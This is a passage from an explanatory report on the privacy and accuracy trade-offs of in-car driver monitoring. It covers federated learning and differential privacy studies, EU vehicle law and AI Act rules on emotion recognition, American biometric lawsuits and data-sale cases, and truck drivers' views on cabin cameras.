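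Wristband data may identify the wearer even without heart readings. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* describes a study called WristPrint, which recognised people from their wrist movements during walking, exercise and even stationary activities.

Body signals don't show passengers, and a casual viewer couldn't interpret a leaked ECG. But these signals can reveal an illness that a face does not, and a driver cannot change their heartbeat after a leak. Heart signals have also been poor at detecting drowsiness on real roads in drivers whose data was not used to train the system.

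### Processing in the car

The simplest protection is to analyse each frame on the car's own computer and then delete it. Nobody can then steal or demand the footage, although a log of warnings would still show when the driver was tired. Deleting frames doesn't reduce accuracy, because the software has already made its measurements. But accuracy can fall if the car's computer can run only a small model.

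A small model can detect yawning about as accurately as much larger ones. *FedADAS* (Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that classify pictures of drivers as yawning or not. The 0.6-megabyte network was 99.3% accurate, compared with 99.4% for a 100-megabyte network and 99.0% for a 255-megabyte one. The smallest network took less than four milliseconds per picture on a small embedded computer. But yawns are easy to see, and the paper does not describe excluding the test drivers from the training data for this comparison. A larger model might still be better at recognising subtler signs in new drivers.

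A car can also keep a few measurements and delete the pictures. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 values, while the eye aspect ratio is one value for each eye. Those two values don't show a face or a passenger, though a driver's usual eye opening and blinking pattern might help to identify that driver.

The measured loss of accuracy from keeping only such features varies. Ersoy and colleagues' personal eye thresholds were about six percentage points less accurate than networks that used the whole eye image. But Ghoddoosian and colleagues' network, which used only blink measurements, outperformed people who watched the full videos. The bigger loss is the ability to check a warning, because a low eye aspect ratio can come from sleep, a squint or a naturally narrow eye, and nobody can tell which without the picture.

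### Altering the face

Software can also disguise a driver's face while preserving the movements that monitoring relies on. *Identity masking effectiveness and gesture recognition* (2023) tested this on videos of real drivers. One version used a Canny filter, which keeps only edges and makes the face look like a line drawing. Another added enlarged eyes drawn with a different edge filter. Both made the drivers harder to identify but left most facial actions recognisable.

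The clips lasted one to four seconds and showed actions such as looking left, right and down. At 15 frames a second, a normal blink covered a few frames at most. The result is encouraging for gaze, but it doesn't show that masked video would preserve the slower eyelid movements of a sleepy driver.

More elaborate programs replace the face with an artificial one that has the same expression. *Face De-Identification* reports that strong methods of this kind keep more than 85% of the original performance at recognising expressions. Software that recognised expressions with 90% accuracy on real faces could therefore fall to about 77% on the altered ones. Redrawing the face might also turn a drooping eyelid into an ordinary open eye, so researchers need to test these methods on people who are actually sleepy.

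Conventional face alteration severely damages the pulse signal in a video, according to the same survey. This protects health information if the system needs only the eyes, but it stops a system from measuring heart rate with the camera.

### Coarser pictures and other sensors

Lowering the resolution removes detail from the whole picture, including the eyes. *Federated Learning for Drowsiness Detection in Connected Vehicles* (Lindskog, Spannagl and Prehofer, 2024) reports that glasses merged with the eyes when driver videos were reduced from 640 by 480 pixels to 80 by 80, and it recommends more than 160 by 160. An open eye 30 pixels wide and 9 high in the original video would be about 4 wide and 1.5 high at 80 by 80. Software could not measure how far such an eye had closed, but it might still detect a yawn, and someone who knows the driver might still recognise the face.

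Other sensors avoid an ordinary picture altogether:

- **Thermal cameras** record heat, so they work in the dark and can detect breathing, but they still show the outline of the face.
- **Depth cameras** measure the distance to each point. The shape of a face can identify its owner, which is how some phones unlock.
- **Event cameras** record only changes in brightness at each pixel. They can time a blink very precisely, but they also capture an outline whenever the head moves.
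- **Radar** produces no picture of the face, but it measures heartbeat and breathing.

The thermal-camera and radar studies described earlier don't show how much accuracy is lost when those sensors replace an ordinary camera. To measure that, researchers would have to record the same sleepy drivers with an ordinary camera and the replacement sensor, then compare the errors.

### Training without collecting the recordings

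Federated learning lets cars improve a shared model without sending their recordings to the manufacturer. A server sends each car the current model, and the car trains it on its own data and returns the changed weights. The server averages the weights from all the cars into a new model, and the process repeats.

In federated learning, each car may have data from only one driver. Changes that help the model with one face can make it worse on another, and averaging the changes can cancel out both improvements. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) lists driver studies in which federated models came close to models trained on pooled data. Two drowsiness studies that made this comparison, *Privacy-Preserving Driver Drowsiness Detection with Spatial Self-Attention and Federated Learning* (Khoa, Son and colleagues, 2025) and *Drowsiness Detection Using Federated Learning* (Dautov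 and Husom, 2024), got quite different results. The table also includes two yawning studies.

| Study | Task | Pooled data | Federated learning | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoa and colleagues | Alert or drowsy | 91.8% | 89.9% with 5 groups, 83.0% with 42 | 6 seen in training, 6 unseen |
| Dautov and Husom | Drowsy or not | 83% | 66% at best | No test on unseen people described |
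| Mujtaba and colleagues | Yawning or not | No matching test | 99–100% with 3 cars, 76–82% with 115 | Seen |
| Lindskog and colleagues | Normal, talking or yawning | No matching test | 99.2% with 2 simulated cars | Seen |

Khoa and colleagues tested federated learning on videos of 48 people from UTA-RLDD, a collection of home videos of real drowsiness. It lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when the training data was divided among five transport operators, and by 8.8 points when each group contained one person, which is closer to the situation in private cars.

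The averaging method also made a large difference. With five groups and plain averaging, the same network was only 75.0% accurate, so Khoa and colleagues had the server favour updates that resembled one another. This could exclude a driver whose unusual eyes produce different updates, and who may already get the most false alarms.

Their model detected drowsiness with 100% accuracy in the people it had trained on. Among the six new people, it scored 100% for three, over 90% for two and 73% for one. Across both groups, these results average at least 96%, which is above the overall accuracy of 89.9%, so they probably cover only the drowsy frames. If so, and if everyone contributed equal numbers of alert and drowsy frames, the model wrongly classified at least 16% of the alert frames as drowsy.

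Dautov and Husom trained one network on pictures of 28 people, first with all the pictures pooled and then with each person's pictures kept separate (federated learning). The federated model mostly scored between 50% and 60%, little better than guessing between two answers, and as low as 16% for some people. The pooled model's accuracy varied from 68% to 83% after the first ten passes through the data, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the federated model never reached 68%.

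Lindskog and colleagues reported 99.2% accuracy, but this is weak evidence of how well their system would work on new drivers, because they divided the video frames at random rather than by driver. Their simulated cars apparently each received frames from many people, which removes the main difficulty of federated learning, that data differ from car to car.

In Mujtaba and colleagues' test, accuracy fell sharply with 115 cars, but the researchers had also switched from a dashboard camera to one at the mirror. As an alternative to plain averaging, they had cars share only their predictions for a common set of pictures. With 115 cars, their larger network was 98.2% accurate on each car's own driver, compared with 76.4% under averaging, but only 77.6% accurate on other people's data.

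This alternative keeps the weights private, but in the experiment each driver contributed nearly 10% of their pictures to the common set. The other cars could therefore receive the faces the method was supposed to protect.

Ordinary federated learning also leaks information. *SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers reconstructed training examples from the updates. Someone still has to label the recordings before a model can learn from them. In Khoa and colleagues' plan, the videos stay with the local operator, but trained staff watch them and mark long eye closures, yawns and nods.

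### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one training picture. During training, the program caps each picture's influence on the weights and adds random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one picture can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowed failure probability. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns very little about any one picture.

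Gül and colleagues measured how privacy protection affected accuracy in classifying pictures of ten driver activities, such as texting and drinking. A model trained with ordinary federated learning was 93.8% accurate. Adding noise to protect privacy reduced accuracy to 80.0%, more than tripling the error rate, and made training take 23 times as long. The study tested detection of distraction rather than drowsiness, and the paper does not state whether the test drivers also appeared in the training data.

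The formal protection they got in return was very weak. They set ε at 4 for each round, but the leakage accumulated to about 49 over 120 rounds. That makes the factor about 10²¹, which rules out almost nothing. The guarantee also covers only a single picture, and each driver appeared in many. The noise may still make real attacks harder, but a meaningful guarantee would probably reduce accuracy further.

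Drowsiness results with noise are also modest. Khoa and colleagues describe an earlier federated study that examined the effect of noise and tested on new people. Its highest score was about 70%, but they don't give the score without noise.

Encryption reduces accuracy less. Gül and colleagues encrypted the largest changes in each update so that the server could add them up without reading them. Without added noise, accuracy was 95.8%, slightly higher than without encryption. But encryption protects only the updates, so the finished model may still reveal something about its training data.

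### Checking a system after deleting the evidence

The strongest protection, deleting every frame, also removes the evidence of the system's mistakes. In the American truck trial, researchers needed the video to discover that most alerts were false. Checking whether a system fails more often for some groups requires even more personal data, such as each driver's skin tone, age or eye shape. After a crash, investigators may need the last few minutes of video to see whether the driver was asleep.

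A manufacturer could keep recordings from volunteers and delete those of ordinary customers. This can work on a large scale, since the database behind the face-masking study covers about 3,400 drivers over one to two years. A group that large should include some of the few drivers who get most of the false alarms. But volunteers may not represent all customers, and old recordings are of limited use for testing a new camera.

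Short clips from customers' cars cover a wider range of people. If a car saved ten seconds of video around each alert and gave 0.5 false alerts an hour, it would keep about five seconds of false-alert video per hour. Reviewers could count the false alerts but would never see the drowsy episodes the system missed. Saving some clips at random would help, but if drivers are drowsy 2% of the time, only about 20 of every 1,000 random clips would show a drowsy driver. For crashes, the car could hold the last three minutes of video, continually overwriting anything older, and save them only after an impact.

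Synthetic data, such as the artificial faces used by Ngxande and colleagues and by Wolter and colleagues, don't require recordings of customers. Engineers can generate the same blink with different skin tones, glasses and eye shapes, which is a good way to investigate a known fault. But the pictures contain only what the engineers thought to include, so a test could easily omit a trucker looking down at a logbook.

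## Law, lawsuits and drivers' views on in-car monitoring data

The driver monitoring systems that EU vehicle law requires must delete their data, which puts privacy ahead of keeping evidence. In the United States, the main disputes are about cameras in trucks and delivery vans, which save clips for people to watch.

### The privacy clauses in EU vehicle law

EU law requires two warnings that depend on the driver's state. DDAW warns of drowsiness, and ADDW (advanced driver distraction warning) alerts drivers who look away from the road for too long. The parent law for both, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), allows the systems to keep only the data they need, requires them to delete those data immediately after processing, and bars third parties from access "at any time".

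The detailed rules for each system add a ban on identifying people. The European Commission's drowsiness regulation requires DDAW to work in normal operation "without the use of biometric information, including facial recognition". This clause is probably aimed at identification, because the same regulation lets manufacturers add physiological measurements. Read literally, it could also rule out measuring a driver's eyelids, since "biometric" can mean any measurement of the body.

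The distraction rules are clearer. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) define biometric data as data allowing or confirming a person's unique identification. They state that ADDW may use the cabin camera, but that the clause "forbids the identification of the person by the ADDW system". The software may therefore detect that an unidentified driver is looking at their lap.

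This makes it harder to use a stored baseline from well-rested drives, because ADDW is not allowed to use the driver's face to decide whose baseline to load. The driver could choose a profile from a menu instead. Otherwise the system has to calibrate itself on each drive, for which the rules allow up to one minute of driving at 20 km/h or more.

Both sets of rules also require the data to stay within a "closed-loop system", which they don't define. The term most naturally means that the system takes in pictures and outputs only a warning. The rules don't define "immediately" in seconds either. A system that calculates PERCLOS over one minute has to keep its eye measurements for that long, though not the pictures.

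Both sets of rules also require that personal data be processed in line with EU data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Moritz Körner, a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Data Protection Board how that law applies to cameras in cars. In *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment*, the Board's chair, Talus (2025), replied that organisations using such cameras must assess the risks, inform people and respect their rights.

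A footnote to the letter adds that ADDW does not make a "solely automated" decision, which the GDPR restricts, because a human decides with help from a machine. A warning leaves the driver in control. The same reasoning would not apply to an employer whose software automatically cut a driver's pay after a certain number of alerts.

A driver who silences the warnings for privacy reasons may still have a camera measuring their gaze. Drivers can silence driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) systems, but the rules don't let them turn off the system itself. For advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) systems, the manufacturer chooses whether drivers can turn off the system, only its warnings, or either one.

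### What changed on 7 July 2026

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU must have advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW), according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Norman (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars* that the rule also covers trucks and buses. The Luxembourg motoring magazine Autotouring explains that the rule previously applied only to models launched since 2024, and now also applies to older models still in production. Owners of existing cars don't have to add anything. The July change concerned distraction, because the drowsiness requirement was already in force.

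The law specifies what the system must do and does not require a camera, although news reports often called it a camera requirement. The parent regulation defines ADDW as a system that helps drivers keep their attention on traffic and warns them when they are distracted. The detailed rules require it to monitor where the driver is looking. At 50 km/h or more, it must warn a driver who looks down into a defined area, which includes the lap and the gear lever, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. In difficult conditions, the system may take another 1.5 seconds.

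A camera is the obvious way to measure gaze this precisely. The French government's information site, Service Public, describes ADDW as a camera behind the steering wheel. The rules also imply an optical sensor, since they require the system to detect a blockage if the sensor measures no light. DDAW does not need a camera.

According to a report that month by the German news agency dpa, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitaler Aufpasser*, a spokesperson for Germany's federal data protection authority said that two of the safeguards, the ban on passing data to third parties and the duty to delete data immediately, met data protection requirements. This judgement was a legal one and did not involve a technical inspection of any car.

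The American magazine Reason objected that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the closed-loop rule. According to the German authority, state data protection authorities can check companies' compliance and act on serious breaches, and the federal motor transport authority can inspect samples of vehicles and order a recall. But someone sitting in a car can't tell whether it has deleted a picture, so enforcement depends on inspectors examining the software and the data the car sends.

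Drivers also complained that ADDW beeped when they looked at the scenery or turned towards children in the back. The law requires neither warning, because the area where a driver's gaze must trigger one excludes the windows and anything more than 55 degrees to the side. These alerts must therefore come from measurement errors or from extra warnings, which the rules let manufacturers add. The official spot check would miss many of these errors because it requires only one test driver, who normally has no glasses, hat or beard.

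### When other features use the same camera

The privacy clauses apply to driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) and advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) systems, but not to other uses of the camera. The parent regulation limits what "those systems" may record, and the ban on identification covers only what ADDW does. A carmaker can therefore use the same camera to recognise the owner and adjust the seat, make video calls or estimate the driver's mood. Those features must still comply with the GDPR, which usually treats a face scan used for identification as sensitive data and requires a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process it.

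A cabin camera might send each picture to two programs. ADDW measures the driver's gaze and deletes the picture, while an optional video-call program sends its copy to the cloud. The video-call program does not break the ADDW clause just by using the same camera. If it sent ADDW's gaze measurements to an insurer, however, the ban on third-party access should apply, because the data would come from the mandated system. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the optional program calculates gaze itself from the same raw pictures. The clauses do not mention copies, so a carmaker could probably recreate much of the same information under different rules.

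A general promise to drivers that "the camera's data never leave the car" therefore goes beyond what the law requires. It is true of cars whose camera serves only the required functions, but owners of other cars have to check what each optional feature does.

The clauses also don't cover a camera that a trucking company adds to an existing vehicle. If the deletion rule applied to such cameras, Guardian, for example, could not send clips to its reviewers. In Europe, a company using such a system needs a legal basis under the GDPR. Consent is rarely a good basis, because employees who could lose work by refusing can't consent freely.

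### Fatigue and emotion under the AI Act

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, classes detecting anger as emotion recognition, but not detecting sleepiness. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act's own explanation, quoted in a paper published by the Council of the European Union, lists happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and disgust as examples. Fatigue and pain do not count because they are physical states.

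The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of a car system that tracks posture, facial expressions, eye closure and gaze to detect drowsiness or sudden illness, then alerts the driver or brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The Commission does not count this as emotion recognition, but it does count software that infers anger from a person's face and posture.

The AI Act also defines "biometric data" more broadly than the vehicle rules do, because the data don't have to identify anyone. The Commission gives the example of call-centre software that judges customers' mood from their voices, and notes that it makes no difference whether the software is meant to identify them. Measurements of a driver's brow can therefore count as biometric data under the AI Act even if an ADDW system could lawfully use them.

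Drowsiness and emotion systems can use the same camera and facial landmarks, so their legal category depends on what the software infers. The weak link between scowls and anger gives some scientific support for treating the two differently, but the AI Act's definition does not depend on how accurate either system is.

Stress is harder to classify because a program might infer it from physical signs, such as a fast heartbeat and sweating, but people also use the word for an unpleasant feeling. A supplier can't settle the question by renaming "anger" as "tension" if the software still infers how the driver feels. However, the Commission does not count merely observing an obvious expression, such as a smile, as emotion recognition. Counting frowns could therefore be lawful at work, but labelling each frown "hostile" would be an inference about emotion.

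The Commission's interpretation is not final. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that the Commission published the drafts on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June.

### The workplace ban and the duties elsewhere

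The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The law firm Freshfields explains that "workplace" covers any setting where someone works, so it would include a truck cab. The ban also covers attempts to infer a worker's intentions.

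The exception is narrow. *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that a system must serve solely medical or safety purposes. General wellbeing does not qualify, so an employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, for example. Drowsiness detection does not need the exception because it falls outside the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives the example of detecting pilots' fatigue to prevent accidents.

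Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, state its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties but not the duty to inform people.

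| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work, with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk emotion systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The amendment to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the old deadline for the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new deadline. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the August date for the transparency duties has not changed.

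Under the EU AI Act, a private car that detects its owner's anger would probably count as high-risk even if it only changed the music. In its closest example, the Commission treats a smartwatch that estimates the wearer's mood as emotion recognition, even though nobody else sees the result. But the Act places the duty to inform people on organisations and exempts anyone using a system for purely personal purposes. If everything runs inside the car, the owner need not warn a passenger whose mood the camera also monitors. A carmaker that runs the function as an online service would find it harder to avoid the duty.

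### A haulier's camera, step by step

If a European haulier installs a camera that sounds an alarm in the cab when the driver's eyes close, the AI Act's emotion ban does not apply, because this is fatigue detection. The haulier still has to justify the processing under the GDPR, tell drivers what the camera records and decide how long to keep it. If the system also sends alerts to managers who use them to evaluate drivers, it may become high-risk, because the AI Act puts systems that monitor and evaluate workers in that category.

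A software update then adds anger detection. When the program infers anger from the driver's face, a voice in the cab suggests a break. The system now recognises emotion at work, so it is illegal unless the safety exception applies. The haulier could make a serious argument that visibly upset drivers have more crashes and that nobody but the driver learns the result. But the haulier would also have to show that the software improves safety, which would be difficult with a program that mistakes squinting for anger. The haulier could also detect danger less intrusively, by monitoring hard braking or speeding.

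The supplier then adds a weekly report listing which drivers were angry. If the manager uses it to judge attitude, assign routes or discipline people, the system no longer serves safety alone and the exception no longer applies. Calling the report a "safety score" would not change that. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

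The haulier could lawfully give the manager some of the same information by reporting hard braking recorded by the truck's own sensors, which involves no biometric data and no inference about emotion. Such a report would also be more useful for safety, since the manager can check that the hard braking happened.

### Illinois and the geometry of a face

Illinois has one of the strictest American laws on biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to explain what they collect and get written consent before taking a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry. People can sue over a violation without showing that it caused them any other harm. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

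Truck drivers have sued their employers and the makers of fleet cameras. In *Karling v. Samsara*, a driver alleged that Samsara's dashboard camera scanned his face geometry without proper consent. Samsara argued that federal road safety law overrode the Illinois act, but a federal judge in Chicago allowed the case to go ahead in July 2022. In *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, a driver sued a haulage company and Lytx, the maker of the DriveCam. Lytx later agreed to pay $4.25 million to settle claims by Illinois drivers.

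Neither result establishes that drowsiness detection breaks the law. At such an early stage, a judge assumes the driver's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. A settlement leaves the question undecided.

The central question is whether facial landmarks count as a scan of face geometry if the software uses them only to measure the eyes. Drivers can argue that the points describe the shape of the face, which is what "geometry" means. Manufacturers can reply that the law concerns identification, and that six points around an eye do not identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about Facebook's numerical descriptions of faces in photographs, because they could not identify the person who sued. The argument is weaker for a fleet camera that also recognises drivers by their faces when they start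 a shift.

In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court decided that every scan was a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law. If a company scanned 1,000 drivers once a day for 250 days, damages at $1,000 a scan could reach $250 million. In August 2024, the state changed the law so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method, which reduces the total in this example to $1 million. That is still a good reason for companies to get written consent, which costs very little.

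### Who may sell driving data

In the best-known American case about selling drivers' data, the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors (GM) of collecting and selling the data without proper consent. The data included drivers' locations, collected as often as every three seconds, and records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, but the case did not involve cabin cameras. Some of the data reached companies that insurers use to set prices. Under a settlement announced in January 2025 and finalised a year later, GM may not give such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and it must get consent for most other collection and sharing.

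Texas sued GM over the same practice in August 2024, alleging that it had sold data about more than 1.5 million Texans. An insurer could use a record of drowsiness warnings in much the same way as a record of late-night driving. If most warnings are false, a driver could pay more for insurance because the camera mistook narrow eyes for drowsiness.

Since 2024, a California law has required sellers to tell buyers about a built-in cabin camera, and it bars companies from selling the recordings or using them for advertising. This is closer to the European approach, but it applies to the camera itself and not just to one safety function. Federal law has no equivalent. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives a car's owner control only over data in the crash recorder.

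The federal law that mandates technology to stop impaired driving has no rules on how the data is handled. Opponents in Congress have mostly tried to stop the technology instead of adding such rules. The *No Kill Switches in Cars Act*, introduced in 2025, would repeal the mandate. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off the mandate's funding.

Reason reports that in June 2026 the road safety agency NHTSA sought comments on a study of a prototype that would combine data on gaze, heart rate variability, lane position and time to collision. Such a system might make fewer errors than a camera alone, but its records would also contain health information.

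### Recordings in the wrong hands

In April 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Nine former employees described the sharing. The recordings included a naked man approaching a car and a crash in which a Tesla hit a child on a bicycle. Tesla had told customers that recordings were not linked to them or their cars, but seven former employees said the software they used could show where a recording was made.

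A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action the day after the Reuters report, and two US senators asked the company for an explanation. Most of the recordings Reuters described came from outward-facing cameras, not drowsiness monitoring, but cabin cameras carry the same risk. Tesla collected the recordings to improve its driving software, and people had to watch and label them. Any company that reviews clips of sleepy drivers gives its staff similar access. Only deleting the images before they leave the car protects drivers regardless of how those staff behave.

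Drivers at work face a different problem, because their employer is supposed to see the recordings. In 2021, Amazon began installing Netradyne cameras in its delivery vans. Vice reported that drivers had to sign a form consenting to the collection of biometric information or stop delivering for the company. Later that year, drivers told Vice that the system penalised them when other cars cut in front of them or when they looked in a mirror. These penalties lowered scores that could affect their bonuses.

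Amazon said that accidents had fallen by 48% since it began testing the cameras, but it did not publish enough detail to show how much of the fall was due to them. The figure does not contradict the drivers' complaints, because a system can reduce crashes overall while some drivers are still punished for things they did not do. An error that would only annoy a private motorist can cost a delivery driver money. Employers therefore need a lower rate of false alarms, or a person who checks the clip before any penalty, and drivers need a way to see and challenge the evidence.

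### What truckers and car owners think

The clearest survey of truck drivers is in *Issues and Opportunities with Driver-Facing Cameras* (2023), from the American Transportation Research Institute, a research group linked to the trucking industry. It covered more than 2,000 drivers. The 650 or so who already drove with a camera rated their approval of the cameras at an average of 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer such surveys, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a low score from drivers who had experience with the cameras.

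The question covered driver-facing cameras in general, including recording, distraction alerts and discipline, so it doesn't show how drivers would rate a drowsiness alarm that saved no video. In the Australian trial described earlier, Guardian users worried less about privacy than they had expected to, which suggests that how a company uses the system matters. But the two groups also differed in country, employer and willingness to join a trial.

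Surveys of car owners have often asked broader questions. In 2016, the European branch of the motoring federation FIA published a survey of nearly 12,000 people in 12 countries, in which 90% said that a car's data belong to its owner or driver. That principle is easy to agree with when the question mentions no benefit for sharing the data. The survey also came a decade before ADDW became compulsory in all new cars. A better survey would ask drivers to choose between specific options, such as an alarm that deletes every picture and a more accurate one that keeps ten seconds of video after each alert.

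### The case for recording drivers

Safety bodies support monitoring because drivers' lapses kill other people as well as the drivers. The US National Transportation Safety Board has repeatedly recommended that commercial vehicles have video recorders facing both the road and the driver. Its investigators often have to work out what a driver was doing just before a crash, and a dead or injured driver may not be able to tell them.

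According to ERTICO's *Safer cars, safer roads*, the European Commission estimates that the whole package of vehicle safety rules could save more than 25,000 lives by 2038, but that figure covers automatic braking and many other measures, not driver monitoring alone. In explaining the distraction rules, the Commission attributes 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe to distraction, though a warning would prevent only some of them. Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the insurer Allianz's technology centre, told dpa that field studies show driver monitoring systems can improve where drivers look, but that nobody has yet shown that they reduce crashes in real traffic.

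Employers also argue that cameras protect drivers. In *It's about safety, not a peep show*, the transport lawyer Klepper (2026) writes that modern systems save short clips when triggered by an event, which is less intrusive than continuous recording. A clip can show that a trucker was awake and watching the road when a car swerved in front. Without it, a court may have only two conflicting accounts, and the truck's owner is often the party with more money to pay.

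The same clip can also show that the driver was asleep or holding a phone. Legal and insurance experts consulted for the American Transportation Research Institute's study estimated that footage clears the driver in about half of cases. A driver who can get a copy of the clip has much more to gain from it than one whose employer decides when to release it.

The EU's required systems cannot provide this benefit, because they must delete their data before anyone knows a crash has happened. A haulier who wants such evidence needs a separate camera and a separate legal basis for using it. A camera that saved video only after an impact would preserve the evidence without giving managers a continuous record of the driver.
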